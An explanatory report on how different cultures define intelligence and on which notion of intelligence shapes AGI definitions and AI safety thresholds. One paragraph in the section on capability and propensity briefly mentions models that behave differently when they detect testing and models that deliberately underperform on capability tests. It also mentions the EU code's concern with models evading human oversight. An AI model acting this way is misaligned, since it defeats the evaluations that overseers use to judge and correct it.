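# Whose concept of intelligence do definitions of AGI and AI capability thresholds use?

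## What is a concept of intelligence, and where does one enter AI policy?

Every society that psychologists have studied has some notion of intelligence, but people do not all mean the same thing by it. For *Global minds*, Elansary, Aleghfeli and colleagues (2026) asked caregivers in five places what makes a small child smart, and one mother in Guatemala answered, "He can do puzzles." The psychologist Robert Serpell asked parents in a Chewa village in Zambia to rank local schoolchildren by *nzelu*, the nearest Chewa word to intelligence. According to *Intelligence and Schooling*, Hunger for Culture's review of Serpell's book, the parents went by whether an adult could send the child on an errand and trust the child to do it. The two ideas can coexist, as mothers in Ghana told Elansary and colleagues that a smart child writes the alphabet and also that a smart child washes the plates.

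Companies and governments now define artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI system with roughly the breadth of human ability, and set levels of ability at which a system needs extra safeguards. Both tasks require them to choose which abilities count, and critics ask whose concept of intelligence guides that choice. A separate question is whether a different concept would change anything in practice, such as when forecasters expect AGI or which dangers a safety test catches.

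### Implicit and explicit theories

An implicit theory of intelligence is what ordinary people in a group take "intelligent" to mean. An explicit theory is a researcher's account, usually based on test performance. The distinction comes from Sternberg's *Implicit Theories of Intelligence, Creativity, and Wisdom* (1985). According to Sternberg, psychologists have to discover implicit theories because these already exist in people's heads, and the evidence for them is what people say about intelligence.

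In his own study, Sternberg asked professors of art, business, philosophy and physics at American universities, along with 17 residents of New Haven, to list behaviours characteristic of an ideally intelligent person. Only 17% of the professors replied, but their lists overlapped heavily. Larger groups then rated each behaviour from 1 (extremely uncharacteristic) to 9 (extremely characteristic), and people within a group largely agreed. In an earlier study, from 1981, Sternberg and three colleagues had looked for behaviours whose ratings rose and fell together. Laypeople's ratings formed three clusters: practical problem-solving, verbal ability and social competence, which included admitting mistakes and accepting others for what they are. Experts' ratings were much the same, but Sternberg warned that people in other cultures had quite different ideas of an intelligent person.

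He also thought that explicit theories derive in part from the implicit theories of the scientists who build them. Critics of AI definitions can build on this point, because a researcher who designs a test starts with a learned, everyday sense of what a clever person does. The influence is only partial because results can contradict that sense, for example by showing that two abilities that seem like one are unrelated.

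The psychologist Carol Dweck uses "implicit theory of intelligence" in another, probably better-known sense, to mean a person's belief about whether intelligence is fixed or can grow. Only Sternberg's sense bears on how to define AGI. Two people can agree that intelligence is skill at puzzles and still disagree about whether practice improves it. In *Lay Definitions of Intelligence, Knowledge, and Memory*, researchers asked people what being intelligent means, and hardly anyone mentioned whether ability is fixed or can grow.

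### The general factor and the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory

The best-known explicit theory began with school performance. In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman compared children's results in six subjects and found that every pair correlated positively, meaning that children who did well in one subject tended to do well in the others. A correlation of 0 means that a child's result in one subject doesn't help predict the result in another, while a correlation of 1 means that it predicts it perfectly. Four of his subjects are enough to show the pattern.

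| | Classics | French | Maths | Music |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.83 | | | |
| Maths | 0.70 | 0.67 | | |
| Music | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.51 | |
| Loading on *g* | 0.958 | 0.882 | 0.750 | 0.646 |

Spearman proposed that one general factor, *g*, influenced performance in all the subjects. The loading in the bottom row is the correlation between a subject and that factor. If *g* were the only thing linking two subjects, the product of their loadings would equal their correlation. For French and music, 0.882 × 0.646 is 0.57, which is what Spearman observed. For maths and music, the product is 0.48, against an observed 0.51. Later psychologists, with more tests, found many correlations that a single factor could not reproduce, and added more factors. They kept *g* as a summary, and it typically accounts for 40 to 50 percent of the differences between people on a given cognitive test.

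*g* summarises differences between people, so a person has a standing on *g* relative to others, not a quantity of it in isolation. The correlations between test scores also don't show what causes them. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), in *Unsocial Intelligence*, review the objection that other causal structures could produce the same correlations. Godfrey Thomson, a contemporary of Spearman's, had already proposed one, in which each test draws on an overlapping sample of many small, independent mental processes. The scores would then correlate without any general ability behind them. One can accept this and still use *g* as shorthand for the correlations. For the definition of AI, it matters more that *g* depends on which tests someone chose to give. Spearman did not measure whether the children were reliable on errands, so his table cannot show whether reliability correlates with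 doing well in French.

Many psychologists now sort abilities by the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, or CHC theory, which also rests on test correlations. Niileksela, Robbins and Hajovsky (2025), in *General Ability Level Moderates Cognitive–Achievement Relations for Mathematics*, describe its three levels. At the top is *g*. Below it come about eight broad abilities:

- comprehension-knowledge, which is understanding and using what one's culture teaches
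- fluid reasoning, or solving problems of an unfamiliar kind
- working memory
- learning efficiency
- retrieval fluency
- visual processing
- auditory processing
- processing speed

The bottom level contains more than 80 narrow abilities, such as knowledge of word meanings. Counts vary by source, and *Cognitive–Mathematics Relations*, from July 2026, lists 17 broad abilities. Researchers keep revising CHC theory, which classifies abilities but does not explain why they correlate. None of the eight broad abilities listed here concerns how a person treats other people. These details matter outside test design because some AI researchers have used CHC theory as the template for a definition of AGI.

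### Intelligence as a thick concept

Calling someone intelligent is usually praise. Philosophers call a concept "thick" when it both describes and evaluates. Calling someone brave, for example, describes them as having faced danger and expresses approval. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that intelligence is a thick concept, and that AGI is therefore one too. Anyone who decides which behaviour counts as intelligent takes a position on which behaviour is worth having, even if the work looks purely technical. They say the same of health and well-being, and they do not consider it a defect in any of these concepts. They object to definitions of AGI that present such a choice as a technical matter.

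A researcher might reply that a term can mean whatever its user stipulates, so "AGI" could label a certain set of scores without implying praise, just as *g* can label a set of correlations. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues take this "deflationary" approach seriously, but in the examples they examined, proposals that began as a neutral common language came to rely on tasks chosen because people value them. They seem right that people who define AGI make a choice about value. But analyzing the word can't settle the empirical question of whether another choice would have changed a forecast or exposed a danger that tests now miss.

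### The vocabulary of AI policy

There is no agreed definition of AGI, partly because people confuse breadth of ability with level of ability. Musser distinguishes the two in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models, which learn by predicting the next word in a text, were general but could barely put a sentence together. OpenAI said in September 2026 that AGI might have arrived, or be imminent, with its Astra model. Musser points out that AGI had arrived several years earlier by some older definitions, while by others AI systems still lack essential faculties.

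Any claim that a system matches humans also needs a human baseline, the group of people evaluators compare the system with. A translation program may beat most adults, who know one or two languages, but lose to professional translators. A headline about "human-level" translation could be based on either comparison.

A capability evaluation tests what an AI system can do. The International AI Safety Report 2026, a scientific review commissioned by the UK government, recommends such evaluations for finding potentially dangerous behaviour, according to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*. A capability threshold is a level of ability, or of computing power, at which a company's policy or a law requires extra safeguards or scrutiny. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks, which set out how they plan to manage risks as their models improve.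 The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models applies only to the few providers of the most advanced ones, according to the European Commission's *GPAI Code of Practice*.

### Capability and propensity, skill and responsibility

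The EU code distinguishes capabilities, which are things a system can do, from propensities, which are things it tends to do. According to *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a summary by the law firm BCLP, the code's list of capabilities that can give rise to systemic risk includes offensive cyber skills and the ability to evade human oversight. Its list of propensities includes misalignment with human intent, lawlessness, discriminatory bias and unreliable performance.

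Capabilities and propensities require different evidence. One success shows that a system can do something, but a failure may only mean that the testers prompted it badly. A single case is weak evidence of a propensity. Testers need to know how often the behaviour occurs and under what conditions, including when the system has no sign that anyone is testing it. That last condition has become hard to create because models now more often distinguish tests from ordinary use. Good conduct in a test is therefore weaker evidence of good conduct elsewhere. Capability tests also become less reliable if a model deliberately underperforms.

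The social side of intelligence can be similarly divided into skill and responsibility. Social skill is the ability to understand, cooperate with and influence other people, for good or ill. Social responsibility is the disposition to use one's abilities for others and to meet one's obligations to them. A successful swindler is socially skilled but has little social responsibility. The Chewa have separate words for something close to this contrast. According to a note on Serpell's work by WGBH, the American public broadcaster, *nzelu* covers both *chenjela* (cleverness) and *tumikila* (responsibility). A child on an errand needs cleverness to follow the instructions and responsibility to come back with what the adult asked for.

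Moral competence is a separate ability to recognise what matters morally in a situation, and to judge and act for appropriate reasons. A child who always obeys may be responsible but still lack moral competence if they cannot tell when an instruction is wrong.

English usage blurs these differences. The cluster that Sternberg and his colleagues labelled "social competence" includes admitting mistakes and accepting others, which are dispositions more than skills. This matters for AI because social skill is a capability, while social responsibility is largely a propensity. A test of ability, such as whether a model can persuade people, does not show whether the model respects their interests. So a definition of AGI can leave out responsibility while a regulator still covers much of it under another heading, as the EU code does with lawlessness and misalignment.

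### Three points of entry

A concept of intelligence enters AI policy most visibly through definitions of AGI. OpenAI's charter describes AGI as systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This standard counts a skill, such as looking after a younger sister, only to the extent that people pay for it. Such definitions affect policy indirectly, by shaping what companies say they are building and which event forecasters try to predict the date of.

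A concept of intelligence can also enter policy less conspicuously, through the choice of tests. A company may define intelligence broadly and then measure what is easy to score. The psychologist Edwin Boring complained in 1923 that intelligence had come to mean "what the tests test". Psychologists had set aside most of what the word ordinarily covers in favour of the part they could measure. The same can happen with AI even if nobody involved holds a narrow view of intelligence, because puzzles have answer keys that make them easier to score than trustworthiness.

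The last route is through thresholds in company policies and laws, where the case for an inherited concept of intelligence is weakest. The EU uses a figure of 10^25 operations as a proxy for general capability, without specifying any particular ability, on the assumption that models trained with more computation can do more. Other thresholds start from a particular harm. Judging whether a model can carry out a serious cyberattack requires a view about cyberattacks, but not about what makes a person clever. Ideas about intelligence may still influence which harms people think of, or which abilities seem advanced enough to worry about, but showing that requires evidence about the particular threshold.

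## What do people in different societies count as intelligent?

Critics who say AI companies have adopted one society's idea of intelligence assume that societies have different ideas of it. Psychologists have studied this since the 1970s, mostly in small studies and mostly by asking people about words. In many places, people include respect, helpfulness or tact in what they call intelligence. Many Americans do too, and there is only weak evidence for a simple divide between Western ideas of intelligence based on calculation and ideas elsewhere based on social skill.

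### From a list of behaviours to a theory

The best-known model for this research is the American study that Sternberg published with Conway, Ketron and Bernstein in 1981. *People's Conceptions of Intelligence* (Sternberg, 1980), an earlier technical report on the same work, describes three experiments. In the first, the researchers asked people studying in a college library, entering a supermarket or waiting for trains to list behaviours characteristic of intelligence, academic intelligence, everyday intelligence or unintelligence. In the second, experts on intelligence and laypeople who were not students rated these behaviours, for instance on how characteristic each was of an ideally intelligent person. In the third, laypeople read descriptions of fictitious people and judged how intelligent they were, which tested whether people use their concept of intelligence when they assess others.

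To find a structure in the long list of rated behaviours, the researchers used factor analysis, the family of techniques that grew out of Spearman's work on school subjects. For each pair of behaviours, they checked whether raters who gave one a high mark also tended to give the other a high mark. If the marks for "speaks clearly and articulately" and "converses well" rise and fall together from rater to rater, the two behaviours probably belong to one underlying idea. The researcher then reads the behaviours in each cluster and names it, so a label such as "social competence" comes from the researcher, not the public.

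Spearman correlated children's results, so his factor describes differences in performance. Because Sternberg and his colleagues correlated opinions, their factors show which behaviours people group together in their idea of an intelligent person, but not whether people who reason well are more likely to admit their mistakes.

The method can also miss the part of the concept on which everyone agrees. If every rater gives a behaviour the top mark, its ratings don't vary, so they can't correlate with the ratings of other behaviours. The number of factors doesn't show how much weight people give to each one. The factors depend partly on the questions asked, so a questionnaire with twenty questions about manners is likely to produce a factor for manners.

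The American laypeople's ratings produced three factors: problem-solving, verbal ability and social competence. Social competence included accepting others and admitting mistakes, but also showing interest in the world at large, which sounds more like curiosity than sociability. The experts' ratings were much like the laypeople's and produced similar factors for problem-solving and verbal ability, but their third factor was practical intelligence, such as sizing up a situation well.

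The laypeople also described themselves and took an IQ test. Those whose self-descriptions came closer to the ideal tended to score higher, and Sternberg calls the relationship quite strong. So the everyday American concept is related to what the test measures, but broader. In a later review, *Cultural Explorations of Human Intelligence Around the World*, Sternberg (2002) wrote that conventional tests measure only the first of the three lay factors, practical problem-solving. That seems too strong, since vocabulary questions are common in intelligence tests and surely measure some verbal ability.

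More recent American answers look narrower. *Lay Definitions of Intelligence, Knowledge, and Memory* asked 402 people, with an average age of 23, the open question "what does being intelligent mean to you?" Respondents mentioned problem-solving and said that intelligence has many sides, but they stressed knowledge above all. The difference may reflect a change over forty years, or a gap between young people and everyone else. It may also come from the method, because listing behaviours leaves more room for the less central parts of a concept than typing a quick definition does.

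### Four Luo words

The most thorough study outside the West comes from a village of Luo people in rural Kenya. Grigorenko, Geissler and colleagues (2001), in *The organisation of Luo conceptions of intelligence*, combined fieldwork on language with ratings of real children. Oppong (2020), in *Towards a Model of Valued Human Cognitive Abilities*, a review of African research, gives the details. The team held in-depth interviews with 14 children and 13 adults, followed by two rounds of more structured interviews with 28 and 23 adults. Four words in Dholuo, the Luo language, emerged as the main ways of talking about intelligence:

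- *rieko*: smartness, knowledge, skill, competence and power
- *luoro*: respect and care for others, obedience, diligence and readiness to share
- *paro*: the thinking that goes into solving problems, and also into caring for other people
- *winjo*: the ability to take in what someone is saying or what is going on

*Rieko* is also the umbrella term for the rest. *Understanding Human Abilities in Sub-Saharan African Settings* (Mpofu, Ntinda and Oakland, 2012) explains that the word can take a qualifier. School *rieko* is ability at schoolwork, and *rieko mzungu* is competence with the white man's technology.

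Grigorenko and colleagues illustrated how the four concepts work together with a story about a boy who wakes to find his grandmother and siblings without food for the coming days. He cuts firewood, burns it into charcoal, sells it in town and takes all the money home. He shows *paro* in noticing the problem, *winjo* in working out what to do, *luoro* in his consideration for his family and *rieko* in the skill that earns the money. An intelligence test might measure his planning, but it would not measure his willingness to give his family the money.

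In the second stage, three groups rated 86 children, half of them girls. The raters were other children, teachers, and adults from the community who knew at least three of the children. Not every rater knew every child, and the usual numbered scales did not suit the setting, so the researchers devised a new way to analyse the judgements. Because the raters judged actual children, the factors describe how villagers see differences between people they know. This is closer to everyday use than the American ratings of an imaginary ideal.

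The ratings had two underlying structures, cognitive competence (*rieko* and *paro*) and social-emotional competence (*luoro* and *winjo*). The researchers then compared the ratings with scores on conventional Western ability tests and with school achievement in English and mathematics. Only *rieko* among the four words correlated with these measures. Cognitive competence also correlated with them, but social-emotional competence did not.

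This can be read as evidence that the tests miss half of what the Luo mean by intelligence. A sceptic can reply that Luo raters evidently tell cleverness apart from good character, much as English speakers do, and that the tests measure the cleverness. The correlations fit both readings, because the disagreement is over which of the two structures deserves the name "intelligence". They should also be treated with caution. Teachers know how their pupils do in English and mathematics, so their ratings of *rieko* may partly reflect the marks. For *luoro* the researchers had no outside measure comparable to a test, so these results don't show how accurate the villagers' judgements of it were. *The relationship between academic and practical intelligence* (2001) also tested Luo children's knowledge of herbal medicine, but that concerns what the children could do rather than what the villagers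 meant by a word.

### Errands, chores and making fire

In his work among the Chewa of Zambia, Serpell asked adults without formal schooling which of the children they knew they would choose for tasks such as running an errand or looking after a pot on the fire, and why. According to Mpofu and colleagues, the adults could support their choices with specific occasions on which a child had helped. The method shows how people apply a concept, whereas asking them to define it might draw a polite or well-rehearsed answer. Its weakness is that the task influences the answer, since anyone choosing a child to watch a pot will think about trustworthiness.

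The research followed 46 children over several years and drew on 61 adults. Oppong notes that *tumikila*, the responsible side of *nzelu*, divides into *mvela* (attentiveness and obedience) and *khulupilika* (trustworthiness). The adults' choices predicted how well children carried out village tasks, but performance on those tasks did not correlate with achievement at school.

The Swiss psychologist Pierre Dasen and his colleagues got a similar answer in the 1980s when they asked the Baoulé of Côte d'Ivoire about *n'glouèlê*, the nearest Baoulé word to "intelligence". Willingness to help was central to it, and a child with *n'glouèlê* does chores in the house and the fields without being asked. The Baoulé also recognised technical skill and quickness at school, but valued these mainly when a child used them for the good of the group.

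In Uganda, Mallory Wober asked people to rate the local word for intelligence on scales between opposites such as slow and fast. The Baganda connected intelligence with mental order and thought of it as persistent and hard, whereas the neighbouring Batoro thought of it as soft, obedient and yielding. Mpofu and colleagues conclude from Wober's research that Ugandans see intelligence as essentially social and not as a set of cognitive abilities. The Batoro answers fit that description fairly well, but the Baganda answers don't, because mental order and persistence describe how a person thinks.

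Noyau and Gbeto interviewed 30 parents and 20 teachers in French in and around Lomé, the capital of Togo. They also interviewed ten parents who could not read, using Ewe or the related language Gengbe. Oppong reports that they found three kinds of intelligence: the kind a pupil needs to pass exams, the kind a person needs for practical tasks such as making a fire, and the kind that lets a person behave well among others. Ewe speakers mostly expressed these with verbs and with metaphors about parts of the body.

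Oppong uses the Kenyan, Zambian and Togolese studies to build an African model of valued abilities, consisting of cognitive competence, wisdom and socio-emotional competence. Cognitive competence includes the broad abilities from John Carroll's three-level scheme, one of the foundations of CHC theory. Oppong argues that when African elders speak of cognitive competence, they mean all the analytical abilities that Carroll identified. The model gives less weight to the narrow abilities at the bottom of Carroll's scheme because they have no practical use in themselves. On this account, the Western theory is incomplete but right about most of what it includes, and a broader definition would add to its list of broad abilities without replacing it.

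The model is based on only three field studies. Oppong's searches returned 4,704 records, but these were the only field studies published after 1990 that had set out to discover an African implicit theory of intelligence without imposing one. They are too few to represent a continent, and Oppong calls the model preliminary.

### Taiwan, Japan and one Californian city

Yang and Sternberg (1997) applied the American procedure in Taiwan. They found a general cognitive factor and four others: interpersonal competence, intrapersonal competence (understanding oneself), intellectual self-assertion and intellectual self-effacement. The last two concern when to show one's intelligence and when not to, and have no obvious counterpart in the American results.

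A 1994 study by Chen also looked for the factors underlying Chinese ideas of intelligence, but it found nonverbal reasoning, verbal reasoning and rote memory, none of which is social. The review *On Human Intelligence* suggests that the two studies may have drawn on different Chinese populations, used different methods or studied people at different times. Any of these differences would make a single factor analysis a poor guide to what a nation thinks intelligence is.

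In the 1980s, Hiroshi Azuma and Keiko Kashiwagi asked people in Japan to think of someone intelligent and judge which descriptions fitted that person. Social competence was prominent in the answers, both the outgoing kind that makes a good speaker and the receptive kind that makes a sympathetic listener. The method is biased because people tend to think of someone they admire, and may credit that person with every good quality on the list.

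Lynn Okagaki and Sternberg (1993) compared parents within one American city, San José. They asked immigrant parents from Cambodia, Mexico, the Philippines and Vietnam, and American-born parents of Mexican and of European descent, what makes a young schoolchild intelligent. In every group except the Americans of European descent, parents considered motivation, social skills and practical school skills at least as important as problem-solving, verbal ability and creativity.

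The closer the 359 parents' conception of intelligence was to that of their children's teachers, the better the children did in school. Sternberg concludes that teachers value pupils who show the qualities the teachers associate with intelligence, and that the teachers' idea of it is too limited. That may be right, but the correlation could have other causes. Parents who think like teachers may also have had more schooling, speak better English or find it easier to help with homework.

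### Who counts as wise

The largest recent comparison, *Dimensions of wisdom perception across twelve countries on five continents* (Rudnev, Barrett and colleagues, 2024), concerns wisdom. It covered about 2,700 people in 16 samples (from twelve countries according to the title, but eleven according to the methods section). Participants imagined various people, including a scientist, a teacher, a politician, a 12-year-old and themselves, facing a difficult choice without a clear right answer. Each participant compared one of these figures with nine others on 19 characteristics, such as thinking logically or caring for others' feelings, and then rated how wise each figure was.

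Participants in all eight cultural regions made their comparisons along the same two dimensions, although Rudnev and colleagues had expected larger differences between cultures. The dimensions were reflective orientation (logical thought, self-control and the use of experience) and socio-emotional awareness (attention to feelings, to other people's perspectives and to the chance of being wrong). Reflective orientation correlated with wisdom ratings at 0.47, and socio-emotional awareness at only 0.23. Participants gave the highest ratings to figures they saw as strong in both. Among figures they saw as less reflective, however, they rated those with more socio-emotional awareness as less wise. They thought the scientist and the teacher were about equally reflective and the teacher was more socio-emotionally aware, yet they rated the scientist wiser.

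The results don't show that socio-emotional awareness counted for more outside the West, as would be expected if the West prized reason and everyone else prized social feeling. With reflective orientation held constant, greater socio-emotional awareness was associated with lower wisdom ratings in India, China, South Africa, Slovakia and the combined sample from Japan and South Korea. It had no clear association with the ratings in North America, South America or Morocco.

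That finding is tentative. The two dimensions correlated at 0.69 overall and at 0.88 in India, so their effects are hard to separate. The researchers also supplied the characteristics, so participants could not add any that mattered locally. Rudnev and colleagues acknowledge that using a standard questionnaire may have made the answers more alike. The study used convenience samples, which in Canada, the United States, Ecuador and Peru were made up of university students.

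Wisdom is not the same as intelligence, but people in the United States associate the two closely. Sternberg found that laypeople and most groups of professors there, though not philosophers, linked intelligence more closely with wisdom than with creativity. It is harder to say whether the link is as close elsewhere.

### The findings side by side

| Group | Method | Cognitive components | Social components | Moral components |
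|---|---|---|---|---|
| American adults, 1981 | Listing and rating behaviours; factor analysis | Practical problem-solving, verbal ability | Accepting others | Admitting mistakes |
| Luo, Kenya | Interviews; ratings of 86 children; factor analysis | *Rieko*, *paro* | *Winjo*, consideration | Respect, obedience and sharing, all part of *luoro* |
| Chewa, Zambia | Choosing children for tasks and giving reasons | Cleverness (*chenjela*) | Cooperation | Obedience, trustworthiness |
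| Baoulé, Côte d'Ivoire | Questions about *n'glouèlê* | Technical skill, quickness at school | Helpfulness | Serving the group |
| Baganda, Uganda | Placing a word between opposites | Mental order, persistence | None prominent | None prominent |
| Batoro, Uganda | Placing a word between opposites | None prominent | Being yielding | Obedience |
| Ewe and Gengbe speakers, Togo | Interviews and questionnaire | Passing exams, practical skills | Getting on with others | Behaving well |
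| Taiwanese Chinese | Rating behaviours; factor analysis | General cognitive factor | Interpersonal competence, self-assertion, self-effacement | None separate |
| Japanese | Judging descriptions of an intelligent person | Efficiency, originality | Outgoing and receptive social competence | None separate |
| Parents in San José | Questionnaire about young schoolchildren | Problem-solving, verbal ability, creativity | Social skills | None separate |
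| Eight cultural regions (wisdom) | Comparing ten figures on 19 characteristics | Reflective orientation | Socio-emotional awareness | Humility |

The line between the last two columns is debatable, since consideration for others could go in either. Most entries under "moral" are about social responsibility (obeying, sharing, serving and being trustworthy), and hardly any are about moral competence.

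The closest thing to it comes from philosophy. The Ghanaian philosopher Kwame Gyekye, whom Oppong quotes at length, examined *nyansa*, the Akan word for wisdom, and argued that a person who cleverly manipulates or deceives others would not count as wise. But Gyekye worked from proverbs and customs and did not survey Akan speakers.

### The West and the rest

American laypeople's descriptions of intelligence in 1981 also included a social factor, so the table gives little support to the idea that Westerners mean reasoning by intelligence while everyone else means getting along with people. Social qualities are missing from the explicit theories that psychologists build from test scores. Those theories differ from what shoppers and commuters in Connecticut said as well as from what villagers in Kenya said. An AI company that models its definition of AGI on such a theory has adopted psychologists'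 concept of intelligence, which is narrower than that of the society around them.

Ideas of intelligence also vary within countries. The Baganda and the Batoro live in the same country, and the parents in San José lived in the same city. In Botswana, Mpofu and colleagues had school counsellors list and rate what matters for a student's success. On a scale from 1 to 5, the counsellors gave assessing aptitude an average of 4.05 and readiness to learn 3.96, against 3.71 for community norms and 3.62 for socialisation. The question was about success in school, so it makes sense that these ratings look "Western". The counsellors might have answered more like Serpell's villagers if someone had asked them whom to trust with a pot on the fire.

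Many of the comparisons also mix up culture with age. The 1981 American study asked about an ideally intelligent person, whom most people would presumably picture as an adult, while the Luo, Chewa and Baoulé studies centred on children. Adults nearly everywhere want children to be helpful and obedient, but fewer would count obedience as part of an adult's intelligence. Part of the apparent difference between Connecticut and rural Africa may therefore come from asking about adults in one place and children in the other.

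It can't be the whole explanation, because the parents in San José were all talking about young schoolchildren and still disagreed. The social qualities people name also differ. Americans listed accepting others for what they are, which is tolerance between equals. *Luoro* and *tumikila* include obedience, which implies that some people are entitled to give instructions. In San José, immigrant parents thought it more important for their children to conform to outside standards than to become autonomous, and American-born parents, including those of Mexican descent, thought the opposite. So societies probably do differ, but more in what people expect of one another than in whether they count social qualities as part of intelligence.

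Nobody knows how large the difference is today. Wober's research dates from the 1970s, Dasen's and Azuma's from the 1980s, and the Luo interviews are at least 25 years old. Schooling has spread since then, and it changes what people value. Mpofu and colleagues report that Shona and Ndebele speakers in Zimbabwe already counted superior educational qualifications as part of intelligence, alongside social responsibility. The Ghanaian mothers interviewed by Elansary and colleagues (2026) likewise included both the alphabet and washing dishes. That study is one of the few that asked people in several places an open question, but it asked only about small children.

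### Words that may not mean "intelligence"

A more basic difficulty is that these studies may not all be about the same thing. Oppong writes that African languages have no exact equivalent of "intelligence". Researchers look for the nearest word, find that it covers responsibility as well as cleverness, and conclude that its speakers have a broader idea of intelligence. But the word may mean something else, such as good sense or maturity. Similarly, a Chewa psychologist studying *nzelu* in England might choose "sensible" as the nearest English word, find that it covers reliability, and conclude that the English have a social conception of *nzelu*.

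Specialists translate the Luo word *winjo* differently. Oppong defines it as the ability to process what is said or going on, Sternberg as comprehension of how to handle real-life problems, and Mpofu and colleagues as appropriate deference to adults and authority figures. Only the third definition clearly explains why *winjo* is in the social-emotional half of the Luo ratings, since the first two sound like a cognitive ability. Readers who rely on different English translations could draw opposite conclusions about how social the Luo concept is.

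If Chewa adults use *nzelu* to pick out the children they think most capable, the word shows which abilities they value, whether or not a dictionary translates it as "intelligence". That is enough for a critic who wants to know whose values a definition of AGI reflects. But what people value is not the same as what they think intelligence is. The children in Serpell's study seem to have distinguished the two when they grew up. As young adults, they ranked *ulemu*, meaning respectfulness and compassion, above *nzelu* and all its components. They could accept a definition of intelligence that left out *ulemu* and still object to anyone who valued intelligence more than *ulemu*.

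## Do abilities differ across cultures, or only what people call intelligent?

Asking people what they mean by "intelligent" shows how they use the word, but the psychologist Russell Warne doubts that it shows how minds work. In a passage quoted on the annotation site Hypothesis (2019), Warne and a student, Cassidy Burningham, compare folk beliefs about intelligence to beliefs in elves, goblins and angels, which are widespread but are not evidence that such beings exist. They argue that researchers have to test what people can do in order to learn how mental abilities are organised.

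If children's abilities correlate with one another in the same way across cultures, a Chewa parent and an American psychologist may disagree only about what the word "intelligent" means. A definition of AGI modelled on test performance would then describe human beings in general, and calling it Western would be a mistake.

Warne (2025), in *Is Intelligence Just A Western Concept?*, accepts that cultures disagree about what "intelligence" means. Researchers have reported that Zimbabweans consider caring for family before friends part of intelligence and, in one account, that a person can show intelligence in witchcraft and lovemaking. Warne proposes to stop arguing about definitions and ask whether *g*, the general factor that Spearman found in school marks, appears in every culture.

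### A general factor in 31 countries

For *Spearman's g found in 31 non-Western nations* (2019), Warne and Burningham searched for existing test data from countries that were neither Western nor industrialised, where they thought *g* was least likely to appear. Fradera (2018) explains in *New cross-cultural analysis suggests that “general intelligence” is a human universal* that they counted a country as non-Western if less than half its population was white or European, and that a dataset needed results on at least four cognitive tasks.

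Warne and Burningham gathered 97 samples from 31 countries, including Guatemala, Zambia, Ethiopia, Pakistan and Cambodia. The 52,340 people ranged from two-year-olds to the elderly, though nearly two-thirds of the samples were mostly minors. Some people took translated IQ tests, and others took school tests, neurological tests or tests that psychologists in their own countries had designed. Because the rule for how many factors to keep can make *g* easier or harder to find, Warne and Burningham registered their methods in advance and used two rules.

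In 71 samples (73%), a single factor was enough. In the other 26, the tests fell into two or more clusters, so the researchers analysed the factors as they had the tests, checking whether people who were high on one factor tended to be high on the others. A single higher factor emerged in 23 of those samples, and in one more under one rule but not the other. In the last two, the second step was impossible.

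On average, the first factor explained 45.9% of the differences in test scores, much as in Western samples. When there is only one factor, this percentage is the average of the squared loadings. For Spearman's four school subjects, it is (0.918 + 0.778 + 0.563 + 0.417) / 4, or 67%. In one of the 97 samples, the first factor explained 86.3%. Warne comments on Hypothesis that this was almost inevitable, since the sample took only four tests, three of them written tests of verbal ability. So the percentage depends on the tests as well as on the people who took them.

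The 23 samples that needed a second step are weaker evidence than the 71 that did not. When tests fall into just two clusters, and people who do well on one tend to do well on the other, the second step will almost always produce a single factor. Fradera also points out that finding a single factor in many samples does not prove it is the same factor each time. Thomson's idea of overlapping mental processes could also explain the results.

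The central finding still looks solid. Some of the data came from psychologists who doubt the importance of *g*, including Sternberg, and who had good reason to include tests that would break the pattern. In Ecuador, 217 adults took 11 tests for *A Demonstration of The Positive Manifold of Cognitive Test Inter-correlations*, and all 55 correlations between pairs of tests were positive and large. These results don't compare the average ability of different societies, which Warne and Burningham warn nobody can do without first showing that a test works the same way in each place.

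### Herbal medicine in Kenya

Sternberg suspects that the general factor has more to do with schooling than with the structure of the mind. Western schools teach many subjects at once, which prepares children for tests that sample many skills. Apprentices learn mostly one craft, so Sternberg would expect a general factor to appear less readily in their scores.

The main evidence comes from a Luo village in Kenya, where Sternberg and colleagues tested what 85 children aged 12 to 15 knew about natural medicines. The children had to identify each medicine and know where it came from, what it treated and how much to take. This knowledge was useful because the great majority of them had parasitic infections at any given time, and they treated themselves or others about once a week on average. The team also gave them an abstract pattern-completion test (Raven's Coloured Progressive Matrices) and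 vocabulary tests in English and Dholuo.

As the researchers expected, knowledge of medicines did not correlate with the pattern test. To their surprise, children who knew more about medicines tended to have smaller vocabularies. According to *The relationship between academic and practical intelligence*, this negative correlation remained after adjusting for families' socioeconomic status. The anthropologists on the team thought this was because children tended to put effort into either schoolwork or local knowledge, since most would grow up to farm and many families saw little point in formal schooling.

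That explanation is plausible, but if it is right, the negative correlation does not count against *g*. Suppose that quick learners pick up both words and remedies faster. If some children spend their time on schoolwork and others on learning from their elders, the first group will know more words and the second more remedies. Across the village, the two kinds of knowledge can then correlate negatively even though the same ability helps a child learn both. Vocabulary is a fair sign of general ability only among people who have had a similar chance to learn the words.

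The missing correlation with the pattern test is more awkward for believers in *g*, because nobody in the village had to choose between learning remedies and learning abstract patterns. But with only 85 children, chance can easily shift a correlation by 0.2 in either direction, so the study could have missed a weak relationship. Warne and Burningham also list the Kenyan study among those whose data produced *g*, which is compatible with the missing correlation because a single factor can summarise most of the tests in a battery even if one test is unrelated to it.

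Warne (2025), in *Is Practical Intelligence a Real Ability Separate from General Intelligence?*, objects to the medicine test itself. One question asks what might be wrong with a baby who is crying and has a stomachache. The researchers accepted worms, rotten food, a broken food taboo and the evil eye as correct answers, and rejected only mosquito bites. Warne argues that treating a baby for the evil eye is unlikely to cure the baby and might do harm. This criticism is fair if the test is supposed to measure skill at healing. The answer key makes sense if the test measures whether children have learned what the adults around them believe, but it is then closer to a test of general knowledge than of practical problem-solving. Sternberg rejects this contrast, arguing that every intelligence test, including a vocabulary test, measures developed expertise.

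Gottfredson (2003), in *Dissecting Practical Intelligence Theory*, accused Sternberg's group of selective reporting in its broader case for a separate practical intelligence. The group does accept that conventional tests predict performance in a variety of situations, at least to some degree (Grigorenko et al.).

### Ten minutes of teaching in Tanzania

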